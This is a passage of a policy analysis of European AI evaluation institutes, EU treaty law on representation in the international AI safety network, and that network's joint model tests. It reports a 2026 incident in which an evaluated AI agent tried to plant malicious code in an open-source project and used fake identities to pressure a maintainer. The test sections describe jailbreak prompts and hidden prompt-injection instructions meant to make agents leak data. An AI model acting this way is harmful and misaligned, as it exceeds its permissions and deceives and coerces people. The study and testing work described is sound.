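A special law lets SPRIND decide for itself when compelling reasons justify paying its staff more than comparable federal employees. It can also carry 30 per cent of its annual federal allocation over into later years. DE-AISI would need similar exemptions because it has to recruit people whom AI companies also want, and its research priorities can change within weeks. Registering as a company would not by itself free it from the ordinary rules.

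A GmbH would give DE-AISI a legal identity separate from BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, so the institute could sign confidentiality agreements in its own name. The institute would still not be independent of the government, which, as sole shareholder, would appoint the managing director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information.

Bitkom's *AI Security Institute* (2026) suggests attaching the German institute to the digital ministry and giving one ministry a clear lead, while involving the chancellery and the interior and defence ministries. It also warns against duplicating the work of BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million for the first two years and, according to Fame Systems, at least €75 million a year after that. Pralle and colleagues cite another proposal for €60 million a year and, for comparison, give the British institute's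 annual funding as £66 million. The launch announcement gave no budget or staff numbers, and the two ministries did not respond when asked for them.

An evaluation body without legal powers can still do damage. Wählisch describes an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that the British institute was evaluating took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, though its own team later identified and disclosed the behaviour.

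Wählisch concludes that DE-AISI needs strict limits on external access, continuous monitoring and an independent review of serious incidents. The same reasoning applies to INESIA, whose tests also involve attacks on computer systems. Public evaluation bodies may therefore need supervision even if they cannot give orders.

### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, notes that most of the leading external organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. The Commission therefore wants another evaluator at Union level and plans to launch a call to establish an "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models in 2027. Its work must include cybersecurity, and the plan mentions biotechnology among other areas.

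The capacity would test what models can do and how well their providers' safeguards work. It is meant to build on expertise in the member states and give early warning of systemic risks. The plan does not specify its legal form. A call could lead to a consortium of institutes or companies, in which case the capacity might not be an ordinary public body, even if it served a public purpose.

According to a footnote in the plan, the capacity "will not be a conformity assessment body". Its evaluations will support compliance, but it will not certify a model as lawful.

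The EU capacity's results could still reach the regulator quickly. The code of practice requires signatories that provide models with systemic risk to involve qualified independent external evaluators. They must also give the AI Office any available external evaluation reports together with their own report on the model. If a provider chose the EU capacity as its evaluator and the tests found weak safeguards, the AI Office would have a reason to ask further questions or evaluate the model itself.

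The capacity would have used no power and given no legal verdict, so it would meet the last two conditions of the definition. But its tests would be much closer to enforcement than a voluntary INESIA test, because they would be part of a process that providers follow to show compliance. Bodies labelled "non-regulatory" can therefore differ greatly in what happens to their results.

The evaluator's independence will depend partly on who pays for its work. If providers choose and pay the evaluator, one known for being strict could lose business. If the Union pays, providers may worry that the evaluator is too close to the Commission. The Commission also plans to propose criteria for outside evaluators under the code, which could help with the first problem if they cover financial ties as well as technical skill.

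### The ENISA and JRC testing platform

The same plan includes a testing platform, which is separate from the evaluation capacity. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), are to develop it by the end of 2026, possibly by upgrading a platform that the JRC already manages.

The platform is for organisations that want to use AI to defend themselves. Suppose a hospital operator wants to know whether a model can find and repair flaws in its software without disrupting patient care. The operator would supply its own model access and tools, pay its own costs and remain responsible for its test method. The tests could run on a simulated copy of the hospital's systems, known as a cyber range, so mistakes would not affect patients. ENISA would control access to the platform and combine participants' results.

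Participants use the platform to test whether a model suits a particular defensive task. The Commission states that the platform is not for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the AI Act. The evaluation capacity would assess the risks a model poses and whether its provider has reduced them enough.

The same experiment can serve both purposes. A model that finds flaws in hospital software for a defender may find them equally well for an attacker. The difference lies in how the result is used, and shared confidentiality rules will have to specify whether a worrying finding may be disclosed outside the platform.

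The platform's participants design and run the tests, so it does not meet the definition of an evaluation body and is better understood as a shared laboratory.

| | INESIA | DE-AISI | EU evaluation capacity | ENISA and JRC platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Grouping without legal personality | Virtual for now, permanent form undecided | Open until the Commission's call | Testing facility |
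| Parent | SGDSN and DGE | Digital and interior ministries | Undecided, with support from the Commission | ENISA with the JRC |
| Powers over AI companies | None of its own | None | None, and no role in certifying conformity | None |
| Main tasks | Test models, help secure them, support regulation | Test models, advise the federal government | Test models and safeguards for systemic risk | Let users test AI for cyber defence |
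| Staff or budget | Staff from four members, support from France 2030 | Core from BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, no budget announced | Start planned for 2027 | Participants pay their own costs |
| International role | France's institute in the Network | Contacts with France, the UK and the AI Office | European alternative to evaluators based abroad | Aimed at European authorities and operators |

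### When the testers come from regulators

Both agencies at the core of DE-AISI enforce rules in their other work. In its new role under the AI Act, Bundesnetzagentur coordinates the Act's supervision in Germany and acts as federal market surveillance authority for product sectors that had no regulator before (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Existing authorities, such as the financial supervisor Bafin, keep their own sectors. BSI has enforcement powers in information security.

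The two agencies are also supposed to work closely together as regulators. In a statement to the German parliament in March 2026, BSI (2026) welcomed the close link that a draft law created between the Bundesnetzagentur's market surveillance and its own technical expertise. But within DE-AISI, they have to keep their testing separate from enforcement.

Germany separates the functions by mandate. According to Pralle and colleagues, BSI has stated that DE-AISI's design does not include regulatory or market surveillance work. This is legally coherent. An official on loan to DE-AISI does not bring along the Bundesnetzagentur's power to impose fines, so the origin of its staff does not by itself make the institute a regulator.

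The mandate is less effective at controlling what people know. For example, an engineer from the Bundesnetzagentur might work at DE-AISI for six months and see, in a voluntary test, that a model's safeguards fail when users ask for help attacking a power grid. If colleagues are investigating an AI system built on that model when the engineer returns to the agency, the engineer can tell them which safeguards to examine without handing over a document.

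The agency could then ask the Commission to act against the model's provider. Pralle and colleagues expect that some providers will fear this and refuse access. They suggest that DE-AISI might share only general findings about AI risks with BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur, and withhold confidential information about individual developers that the agencies could use as regulators. That would be difficult while those agencies supply the institute's core, but easier once DE-AISI had its own staff, computers and files.

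Wählisch has the opposite concern, that without a formal process for acting on evaluations, DE-AISI could do impressive research that changes nothing. He wants Germany to settle in advance which authority can demand a correction, when BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office must become involved, and when the public should hear about a risk.

The two proposals conflict when a test reveals a serious danger in a particular company's model. A strict wall would preserve the company's trust but could leave the regulator unaware of a danger the state already knew about. An open channel would inform the regulator but might discourage companies from allowing such tests.

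A reporting threshold published before companies grant access would probably be the best compromise. DE-AISI would keep ordinary results to itself but report evidence of a specific and serious danger to a named authority. Some companies would still refuse access, but a government could hardly defend a promise to keep quiet about an imminent attack on its hospitals.

France, by contrast, has made support for regulation an official task of INESIA, so companies have less reason to expect its evaluation work to be completely separate from regulation. Of INESIA's four members, Inria and LNE are research and measurement organisations, while ANSSI and PEReN work closer to the state's regulatory tasks.

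The software tool PANAME is one example of how testers can help a regulator without passing on a company's secrets. Lausson (2026) reports in *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* that France's data protection authority, CNIL, published the first version on 7 December with Inria, ANSSI and PEReN. The free, open-source software checks whether an AI model has retained personal data from its training. CNIL enforces data protection law, and the other three publishers are members of INESIA, although PANAME is not an INESIA product.

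Regulators can use PANAME in an investigation, and companies can run the same check before one begins. The engineers who helped build it have shared a method, not confidential results about a particular model. This comes close to what Pralle and colleagues recommend for Germany. France will find it harder to keep evaluation separate from enforcement if INESIA tests an unreleased model under a promise of confidentiality and a regulator then asks for the result.

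## Who may speak for Europe under EU treaty law

The rules on whether a public body may sit in an international meeting are mostly much older than the AI Act, and the EU's Court of Justice developed many of them in disputes about lorry crews, ports, chemicals and wine. A body's right to sit does not depend on its power over AI companies. No court has yet applied the rules to the Network.

### Enforcing rules, making agreements and speaking

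Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models inside the Union. External competence is the power to act towards other countries and international bodies. The Union may hold this power alone or share it with its member states. Representation concerns only which institution speaks for the Union once it has a position.

Having one of these powers does not give the Commission the others. The Commission enforces EU competition law against companies, and in 1991 it concluded an agreement with the United States on cooperation in that field. France challenged this, and in *France v Commission* (C-327/91) the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act. The Court held that such an agreement was for the Council, where ministers of the member states sit, to conclude, even though the Commission had the power to apply the competition rules within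 the EU. The same reasoning would defeat a claim that Article 88 by itself makes the Commission Europe's sole representative on AI models.

Article 17(1) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) gives the Commission the task of representing the Union externally, except in foreign and security policy and a few other cases. The Court of Justice explained the scope of this task in *Commission v Council (Organisation maritime internationale)* (2022). Croatia, which then chaired the Council, had emailed a paper on the greenhouse gas emissions of ship fuels to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, on behalf of the 27 member states and the Commission. The Commission argued that it should have sent the paper itself, in the Union's name.

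The Court ruled against the Commission, although it agreed that the Commission's task of representing the Union is the same whether the Union's competence is exclusive or shared. That task covers only the Union. Member states choose their own spokesperson, even when they act jointly in the Union's interest, and the treaties do not oblige them to choose the Commission.

In the Network, the Commission's delegate therefore speaks for the Union but has no automatic authority to speak for France. The French delegate does that, but cannot present a French view as the Union's.

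The Network's founding text lists the "European Commission" as a member, while later lists have "European Union". The shipping case suggests that this difference may matter, because an organisation that admits the Commission has not necessarily admitted the Union. The Commission has had its own cooperation arrangement with the IMO since 1974. The Court of Justice refused to treat the Union as a party to that arrangement, so the Commission could send papers to the IMO in its own name while the Union had no status there. The Network's later lists make this less of a problem, but they don't show when or how the seat passed from the Commission to the Union, if it did.

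### When only the Union may conclude an agreement

The original treaties contained few express powers to deal with other countries. De Baere and Koutrakos describe how the Court responded with a doctrine of implied powers, which the member states later wrote into the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU).

The leading case is *Commission v Council* (22/70), decided in 1971 and known as ERTA after a European agreement on the working conditions of road transport crews. The European Community, the EU's predecessor, had already adopted rules on the subject. The Court held that once common rules exist, member states may no longer take on obligations to non-member countries if those obligations affect the rules. Otherwise, a member state could make separate commitments on a matter that the member states had agreed to handle together.

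Article 216(1) TFEU lists the situations in which the Union may conclude an international agreement, for example where it needs one to achieve a treaty objective. Article 3(2) determines when only the Union may do so. This includes cases where an agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope", a provision that writes the ERTA rule into the treaty. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) summarises the Court's test, under which an agreement can have this effect if its subject overlaps with Union law or if Union law already covers the subject to a large extent.

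Under Article 218, the Council authorises the negotiation and signature of an agreement and then concludes it, in many fields only after the European Parliament has consented. Under Article 218(9), the Council also decides the Union's position in a body set up by an agreement when that body is about to adopt acts with legal effects.

### A binding treaty: the Council of Europe's convention on AI

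The Union has used this procedure for the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, which drafted the convention, is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU and from the EU's Council.

The Council of the EU decided that the Union would sign the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, authorising the signature on 28 August 2024. Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová signed for the Union in Vilnius on 5 September, as De La Feld (2024) reported in *Council of Europe, first artificial intelligence treaty drafted*. In June 2025, the Commission proposed that the Union conclude the convention. Parliament consented on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework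 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of the EU approved it on 21 April, and the Union ratified it in Chișinău on 15 May, the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

No member state signed alongside the Union. According to the recitals of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080 of 21 April 2026* (2026), the convention and the AI Act largely coincide, so concluding the convention may affect common rules. The Union therefore has exclusive external competence, and only the Union should become a party.

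The Dutch government's treaty database entry on Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, of which only the EU had ratified. The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. Since the EU's member states are not joining it themselves, those three must be non-EU countries such as Norway, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

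As a single party representing 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members, the Union wants 27 votes in the convention's Conference of the Parties. If it cannot get them, the Commission is to propose that the Union empower its member states to join as well. Member states can therefore hold separate seats even where the Union's competence is exclusive, if the Union permits it.

The Council of the European Union attached other conditions. The Commission will invite every member state to send one representative with the Union delegation, and the Council is to help form any position, "whatever its nature". The Commission should also refrain from discussing AI activities that protect national security, because these fall outside both the convention and the AI Act.

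The decision explicitly leaves other instruments open, so it does not by itself rule out a separate French seat in an AI forum. For any future agreement, including on AI, the EU is to assess the division of competences in light of that instrument's specific features. The Network differs from the convention in the feature that matters most for Article 3(2), because its members have not concluded a binding agreement.

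### What changes when nothing is binding

Article 218 does not apply to non-binding texts, but there are still limits on which ones the Commission can sign. In a second *France v Commission* case (C-233/02), France challenged guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had agreed with the United States. The Court dismissed the action in 2004 because the guidelines did not bind either side. It added, however, that a text's lack of binding force does not by itself give the Commission the power to adopt it.

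Twelve years later, the Court of Justice explained what this means in *Council v Commission* (2016). Switzerland had been contributing money to the EU's newer member states under a non-binding memorandum of understanding. When Croatia joined the Union, the Council invited the Commission to discuss a contribution for Croatia with Switzerland. The Commission negotiated 45 million Swiss francs over five years, and in November 2013 two of its members signed an addendum to the memorandum without going back to the Council.

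Both institutions accepted that the addendum was non-binding. The Commission argued that it was merely representing a position the Council had already taken. The Court disagreed and annulled the decision to sign. Signing an agreement with another country, binding or not, requires weighing the Union's interests in that relationship. This is policy-making, which Article 16 TEU assigns to the Council. The Council's approval at the start of the talks did not cover the signature, because nobody could know then what the final text would contain.

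Ten member states, including France and Germany, intervened on the Council's side. Both governments have therefore argued in court that the Commission may not commit the Union to non-binding texts on its own.

### Did the Commission need approval to join the Network?

The Council's lawyers would probably say that the judgment applies to the Network's texts. In their note on it, *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (Council of the European Union, 2016), they extend its reasoning to multilateral texts and call for an explicit Council decision before negotiations and another before signature. They also take the judgment to cover every non-binding instrument whose content involves the Union, even one presented as the work of "a particular institution or service". On that view, calling the Network's member the "European Commission", or describing the AI Office as a technical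 body, would not remove the need for Council approval.

Lawyers for the institution that had just won the case wrote the note, so it gives one side's reading of the judgment. The judgment is narrower in one respect. The Court of Justice called the amount and duration of the Swiss contribution "essential aspects" of the Union's policy-making, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes set out its plans for research and testing in a text that specifies no money or deadline and has no signatures. The Commission could reasonably argue that scientists comparing test methods are doing routine office work, and that this work would stop if ministers had to approve every such contact.

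This argument is stronger for the joint tests than for the act of joining, since the founding text commits its members, at least politically, to work with nine governments towards shared approaches to interpreting tests. The Court's main reasoning did not depend on the Swiss money, which it discussed as an additional point. On balance, the judgment favours Council approval for the founding text, though a court could well distinguish the two cases.

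The founding text does not mention any such approval, but this proves little because the Union's partners had no reason to record its internal procedure in a joint statement. Evidence of an approval would more likely be in the Council's own records. The Seoul Statement of May 2024, which the Union had endorsed, could not easily substitute for an approval, because in the Swiss case even an earlier decision by the Council itself did not cover a later text.

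If the Commission needed approval and did not have it, the consequences would be modest. The Council could have asked the Court to annul the Commission's decision to join, but the treaties normally allow only two months for such an action. In the Swiss case, the Court protected relations with Switzerland by keeping the addendum in effect until a new decision replaced it. A defect in the Commission's membership would be a matter between EU institutions and would not affect France's right to its own seat.

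### What a member state may not do alone

EU law also limits when national governments may act on their own in international bodies. In 2005, Greece asked an IMO committee to consider checklists and other tools for monitoring whether ships and ports complied with international security rules. An EU regulation had already incorporated those rules. In *Commission v Greece* (C-45/07), the Court held in 2009 that Greece had breached its obligations by submitting the proposal on its own.

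The ERTA case was about governments making agreements, whereas Greece had only asked a committee to look at an idea. Cremona (2009), in *Extending the Reach of the AETR Principle*, identifies this as the novelty of the ruling (AETR is the French abbreviation of ERTA). The Court extended the ban to a unilateral act that starts a process which may lead to new international rules, even if those rules would not directly bind the Community.

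Greece pointed out that it had joined the IMO before it joined the Community. According to *Case C-45/07, Commission v Greece* (2009), this argument failed partly because Greece did not show that its IMO membership required it to submit the proposal. France would have the same difficulty because the Network's founding text does not require any member to propose anything.

The case also shows how easy it is to confuse the different powers. When the Commission announced a formal warning to Greece in the notice *Griekse onderhandelingen over scheeps- en havendiensten met IMO negeert bevoegdheden Europese Commissie* (2005), it accused Greece of disregarding "the Commission's exclusive external competence". The competence belonged to the Community, and the Commission's task was to defend it.

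Greece's case concerned exclusive Union competence, but Sweden's showed that a member state can also breach EU law by acting alone where competence is shared. In July 2005 Sweden proposed on its own that PFOS, an industrial chemical, be added to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants. The Union and all its member states were parties to the convention. The Council had not formally decided which substances to propose, so Sweden argued that there was no common position to respect.

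In *Commission v Sweden* (2010), the Court of Justice held that an EU common position does not need a specific form as long as its content can be proved. The Court relied on Council conclusions from March 2005 and the minutes of a working party that met eight days before Sweden proposed listing PFOS under the Stockholm Convention. It found that these documents established a common strategy of not proposing PFOS for listing at that time, partly for economic reasons.

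Sweden had therefore breached its duty of sincere cooperation, which is now in Article 4(3) TEU and requires the Union and its member states to assist each other and avoid undermining common aims. The duty applies whether or not the Union's competence is exclusive. But the Court also looked closely at the risk that Sweden's proposal could lead to an amendment to the convention that bound the Union against its wishes. The voting rules increased this risk, because the Union loses its vote if any member state casts its own.

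The third limit comes from a court case concerning the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), which recommends, among other things, methods for analysing wine. At the time, 21 EU member states belonged to the OIV. The Union was not a member, but the Commission could attend expert meetings as a guest. In June 2012 the Council adopted a Union position on a series of draft recommendations and instructed the 21 states to express it together at the OIV's assembly in Izmir. Germany, which had voted against this decision, asked the Court to annul it.

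Germany argued that Article 218(9) applies only to agreements to which the Union is a party, and only to acts that are binding in international law. The Advocate General, who gives the judges an independent opinion, had agreed with Germany on both points (Peers, 2014), but the Court of Justice rejected both arguments in *Federal Republic of Germany v Council of the European Union* (2014).

The OIV's recommendations were voluntary under international law, but EU legislation had given them force. Under one regulation, the methods for analysing wine "shall be those recommended and published by the OIV". Another provision required the Commission to "base itself" on the OIV's recommendations when authorising winemaking practices. The Court held that recommendations capable of "decisively influencing" EU legislation in this way have legal effects. The Council could therefore set a position on them.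 As a result, according to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, the member states must represent the Union's formal position.

### The argument against France's seat

Put together, these cases support a serious argument that France should not sit in the Network separately. It has four premises.

1. The AI Act contains common EU rules on evaluating general-purpose models.
2. A member state may not, on its own, make an international commitment that may affect common EU rules, or start a process that may lead to one.
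3. The Network works towards common practices for evaluating the same models, and these may affect the Act's rules.
4. By holding its own seat, France takes part in that work on its own.

If all this is true, the argument runs, France's seat conflicts with EU law.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act does not list these protocols, so an international body that defines good practice could influence what the duty means. However, the Act does not regulate how a government tests a model for its own information.

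The rule against a member state acting alone is good law after *Commission v Greece*, but it is less clear whether the Network's work can affect the Act. Its members have published non-binding guidance and lists of open questions. The IMO committee that Greece approached had decision-making powers under binding conventions. The Network has no documented powers of this kind, so a French proposal there does not obviously start a process towards rules.

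The argument fails most clearly at its last step. Greece lost its case because it had submitted a proposal to the IMO, but it kept its seat there. Sweden remained a party to the Stockholm Convention, and 21 member states remained in the wine organisation. In each case the Court restricted what governments could do in an international body without questioning their right to belong to it. The same approach would forbid France from certain acts in the Network, such as proposing on its own a practice that would affect the Act, but would let it keep its seat.

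The Union needs its member states to act in its interest at the IMO because it cannot join that body itself. In the Network, the Union has its own seat and does not need a French one. France does not have to justify its seat on that ground, however, because EU law doesn't require a member state to show that its seat is useful to the Union. A member state needs permission only where the Union's competence is exclusive, and under the relevant part of Article 3(2) exclusivity requires an agreement that affects common rules.

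### How far the technical and security replies go

France's most obvious defence is that the Network is technical, by its founders' account, and that measuring models does not make law. Article 4(3) TFEU (not Article 4(3) TEU, which contains the duty of sincere cooperation) offers some support. It lets the Union run research programmes but bars it from displacing the member states' own competence in the field. As long as INESIA is comparing ways to measure a model's abilities, France can say that it is doing research with foreign colleagues.

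Describing a body as technical is not enough, however. The wine organisation's founding agreement also describes it as a body "of a scientific and technical nature", but Germany still lost its case. The judges considered how EU law used the organisation's recommendations. By that standard, the argument that the Network is technical works only as long as EU rules do not incorporate its output.

France's other defence is national security, which remains the sole responsibility of each member state under Article 4(2) TEU. INESIA's work on cyberattacks and foreign information manipulation comes close to this area. If the Network discusses how to test whether a model could help attack a military network, the Commission may well be the wrong body to speak for Europe. The Council has already told the Commission to keep out of such matters under the AI convention, and much the same reasoning would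 apply here.

But most of the Network's published work concerns general questions of method, which matter to everyone who tests models, including security services. The Court has also held in other fields, including the retention of telephone data, that a government does not escape EU law just by invoking national security. France can therefore use the defence for particular items on the Network's agenda, but not for everything it says there.

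The duty of sincere cooperation applies even where both defences hold. A critic could use *Commission v Sweden* to argue that France must not depart from a common European position in the Network. The critic would first have to prove that such a position exists. Minutes of the AI Board might serve as evidence, though no court has used them in this way. The critic would also have to show harm to the Union. Sweden's proposal could have led to a rule that bound the Union, whereas a French view on testing methods would bind nobody.

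The Commission also owes the member states a duty of cooperation, so it could hardly complain that France had ignored its plans for the Network if it had not shared them.

### A test case: a Network standard in the AI Office's hands

Suppose the Network adopts a standard for measuring whether a model helps people break into hospital computers. The standard sets the tasks, the number of attempts and the threshold score that should cause alarm. The French delegate wants a higher threshold than the AI Office, and the members settle on the French figure. Some months later, the AI Office starts applying the standard to providers.

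France has not enforced anything, and the Commission could have chosen another standard. The Commission also kept its role as the Union's representative, since its delegate spoke for the Union throughout. The remaining questions are about external competence and sincere cooperation, and the answers depend on how the AI Office uses the standard.

| Use of the standard | Legal effect in the EU | What France may do in the Network |
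|---|---|---|
| The AI Office uses it as one method among several in its own tests | Probably none | Argue for a different method or threshold |
| Commission guidance treats it as the state of the art | Arguable, no ruling | Argue its case, but coordinate before backing changes |
| A binding EU act requires providers to follow it | Probably the same as for the wine recommendations | Support only what fits the Union's position |

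In the simplest case, the AI Office's engineers find the standard useful and run it alongside their own tests, as they might with a method from a university. The standard has then influenced a test but no rule, so *Germany v Council* would be a poor guide.

Commission guidance is a harder case, and no court has decided whether guidance under the AI Act would be enough. If the Commission announced that it would normally accept evaluations that follow the Network's standard, most providers would follow it, and the alarm threshold would in practice separate sufficient from insufficient caution. But a provider could still show that another method was as good, and the Court was referring to legislation when it wrote of recommendations "decisively influencing" EU law.

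A binding reference most closely resembles the wine case. Once an EU act obliges providers to use "the standard published by the Network", every revision of the standard changes what European law requires of them. Nine governments, eight of them outside the Union, would then help decide those requirements. The Union would have a strong reason to decide on its position before each revision, and France would have a duty not to work against that position.

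In the wine case, the EU regulations already referred to the OIV's recommendations when the vote approached, whereas in this example the Network adopts its standard before EU rules refer to it. If the AI Office had not announced any plan to use the standard, France could hardly have known that it was influencing EU rules, and it would be hard to blame for pressing its own figure. If the AI Office had announced its plan beforehand, the situation would be much closer to *Commission v Greece*, because France would knowingly have promoted a text that was on its way into EU law.

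The wording of Article 218(9) is a further obstacle to applying the wine ruling directly. The article covers positions in "a body set up by an agreement". A 2001 treaty established the OIV, but the Network grew out of a statement of plans. No court has decided whether such a forum qualifies, though a literal reading would exclude it.

That would not let the Commission settle the Union's position alone. In *Council v Commission*, the Court held that the decision to sign a non-binding agreement belonged to the Council because it was policy-making, and choosing an alarm threshold for the whole European market looks like policy too. In its decision on the AI convention, the Council already distinguishes positions under Article 218(9) from positions under Article 16(1) TEU and wants to help form both. It could demand the same for the Network.

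The Council may fail to agree, as it did twice in 2011, when it did not adopt the positions the Commission had proposed on wine. The Commission told the member states that they had to oppose any recommendation likely to alter EU rules, but their delegations joined in approving several recommendations at the OIV's assembly that June. The judgment in Germany's case concerned the 2012 decision and did not settle whether the member states had been entitled to approve those recommendations.

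*Commission v Sweden* suggests caution. The Court of Justice restated in that case that member states can have special duties to act or abstain once the Commission has put a proposal to the Council, even if the Council has not adopted it. A French delegate facing a vote on a standard that already bound providers, with a Commission proposal stuck in the Council, would be safest asking the Network to postpone the vote. In 2012 the Council gave its wine delegates a similar instruction for cases in which new scientific information might affect the Union's position.

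## What the two European members did in the network's joint tests

Members of the Network don't have to take part in its tests. The United States was still a member in July 2025 but was not among the nine that took part in the joint tests published that month. Doing much of the testing also doesn't entitle a member to speak for others. Singapore has run tests in ten languages, but this gave it no right to state Japan's or Kenya's view of the results.

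Saying that the AI Office or France "represents Europe" in the Network could therefore mean that it has a seat, does the technical work, or states a position for other Europeans. The Network's reports show clearly who has a seat and fairly well who does the technical work, but they contain little about positions stated for other Europeans.

The members have published three joint testing exercises.

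| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Test methods | Safeguards across languages, hacking ability | AI agents: data leaks and fraud, hacking ability |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Anonymous, labelled A to F |
| Languages | 14 in one of the three tests | 10 | 9 for data leaks and fraud |
| Ran the main tests | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, UK | Singapore, UK, AI Office, Australia |
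| AI Office | No specific task on record | Input and analysis on hacking | Ran hacking tests, read transcripts |
| French bodies | No specific task on record | Supplied a hacking benchmark | Supplied tasks, worked on French, tried another grading method |

### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, and their technical staff met every week. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the other members gave "input" but does not give details. Neither European member has any other documented task in this exercise.

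The three institutes used public benchmarks: school maths problems (GSM8K), reading questions, some of which have no answer (SQuAD2.0), and a test in fourteen languages (MMMLU). They knew the first two were probably too easy to reveal much about the model, but they mainly wanted to learn what happens when several governments run the same test.

On the maths problems, the first results from Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States differed by more than five percentage points. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing code and logs, they traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer and to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the United Kingdom's 94.8 and the United States' 96.4.

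The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent more time improving the instructions. It measured an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82.7 per cent, while Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and measured 77.5 and 73.3 per cent respectively. None of these scores is wrong, and a similar gap between the AI Office and INESIA would not by itself be evidence of a mistake or a political motive.

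Only the American institute ran the language test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests and based the next exercise on that idea.

### February 2025: a French benchmark and a French company's model

The second exercise was part of the Network's meeting in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025, at the time of France's AI summit. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the exercise. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on languages in full.

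Singapore tested two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, using questions about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Members produced more than 6,000 new translations. Another model graded the answers, and human reviewers then checked them in the languages they knew.

Reviewers judged one model's answers acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other's 73.7 per cent. Vij and colleagues don't say which was which, so readers can't tell whether the model from Mistral, a French company, did better than Google's. Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Privacy was a surprising exception, as both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

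The automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 8.3 per cent of the French ones. The most common disagreements were over answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked about DNA testing a lock of hair they had from a named person. The model explained the practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The grader accepted the answer, but the human reviewer rejected it because its tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

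Human reviewers apply their own country's law when making such decisions. Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, noticed that one question about infringing copyright involved a poem by T. S. Eliot. His copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. French reviewers would likewise judge by the law and customs they know, so their labels may not be valid for Poland or Greece.

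The European Union also took part in this strand, but it is unclear what a Union reviewer would have checked that a national one could not. Even with two European seats, the second and third exercises covered only English and French of the Union's 24 official languages, leaving out German, Polish and Spanish, among others. Kenya could supply expertise in Kiswahili with one seat.

France's most distinctive contribution was to the part on hacking, which the UK led. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) records that the members tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and on an internal benchmark developed by France. The UK ran each of the French benchmark's 13,000 prompts ten times, producing 130,000 answers, compared with 800 for Cybench in two languages.

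France supplied the questions, the UK tested the model on them, and the Commission was one of several members that gave input and helped analyse the results. This arrangement has an advantage when the model comes from a French company, because the French state is not evaluating its own industry's work. The members warned against using the results to judge whether any system was safe or ready for release, and their joint summary gives no hacking scores.

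In November, each institute had chosen its own prompts and settings, which the teams then had to reconcile. This time they agreed on the prompting strategy for the hacking tests in advance and all used Inspect, a British software framework, which made the review faster. They found that human reviewers disagreed despite detailed instructions, even within one language.

### July 2025: data leaks and fraud

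The third exercise, on AI agents, accompanied a meeting in Vancouver and was the largest up to then. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks for each of nine languages. The agents used simulated tools, so a mistake could not send real money or data to anyone.

Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something innocent, but a file or website that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third group was innocent but risky, such as posting a set of tweets from a file when one of the tweets contained a password.

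Model A, the larger of the two agents, passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and Model B about 23 per cent. These pass rates are lower than those in the earlier exercise with ordinary conversations, although the models and tasks also differed. Each result comes from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

Model B did not necessarily do something harmful in the remaining 77 per cent, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent request or could not operate its tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks ended in such execution failures. The pass rate therefore does not distinguish dangerous behaviour from incompetence, and a weak agent could become more dangerous as it learned to use its tools.

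In the main test, the grading model had to identify the kind of task and then decide whether the agent had handled it acceptably. The French team pointed out that the testers already knew the kind of task, so the first question could only introduce errors. The team replaced it with a question about whether the agent's tool calls had failed. Testers can use the answers to calculate how often an agent uses its tools successfully, which the original grading did not allow.

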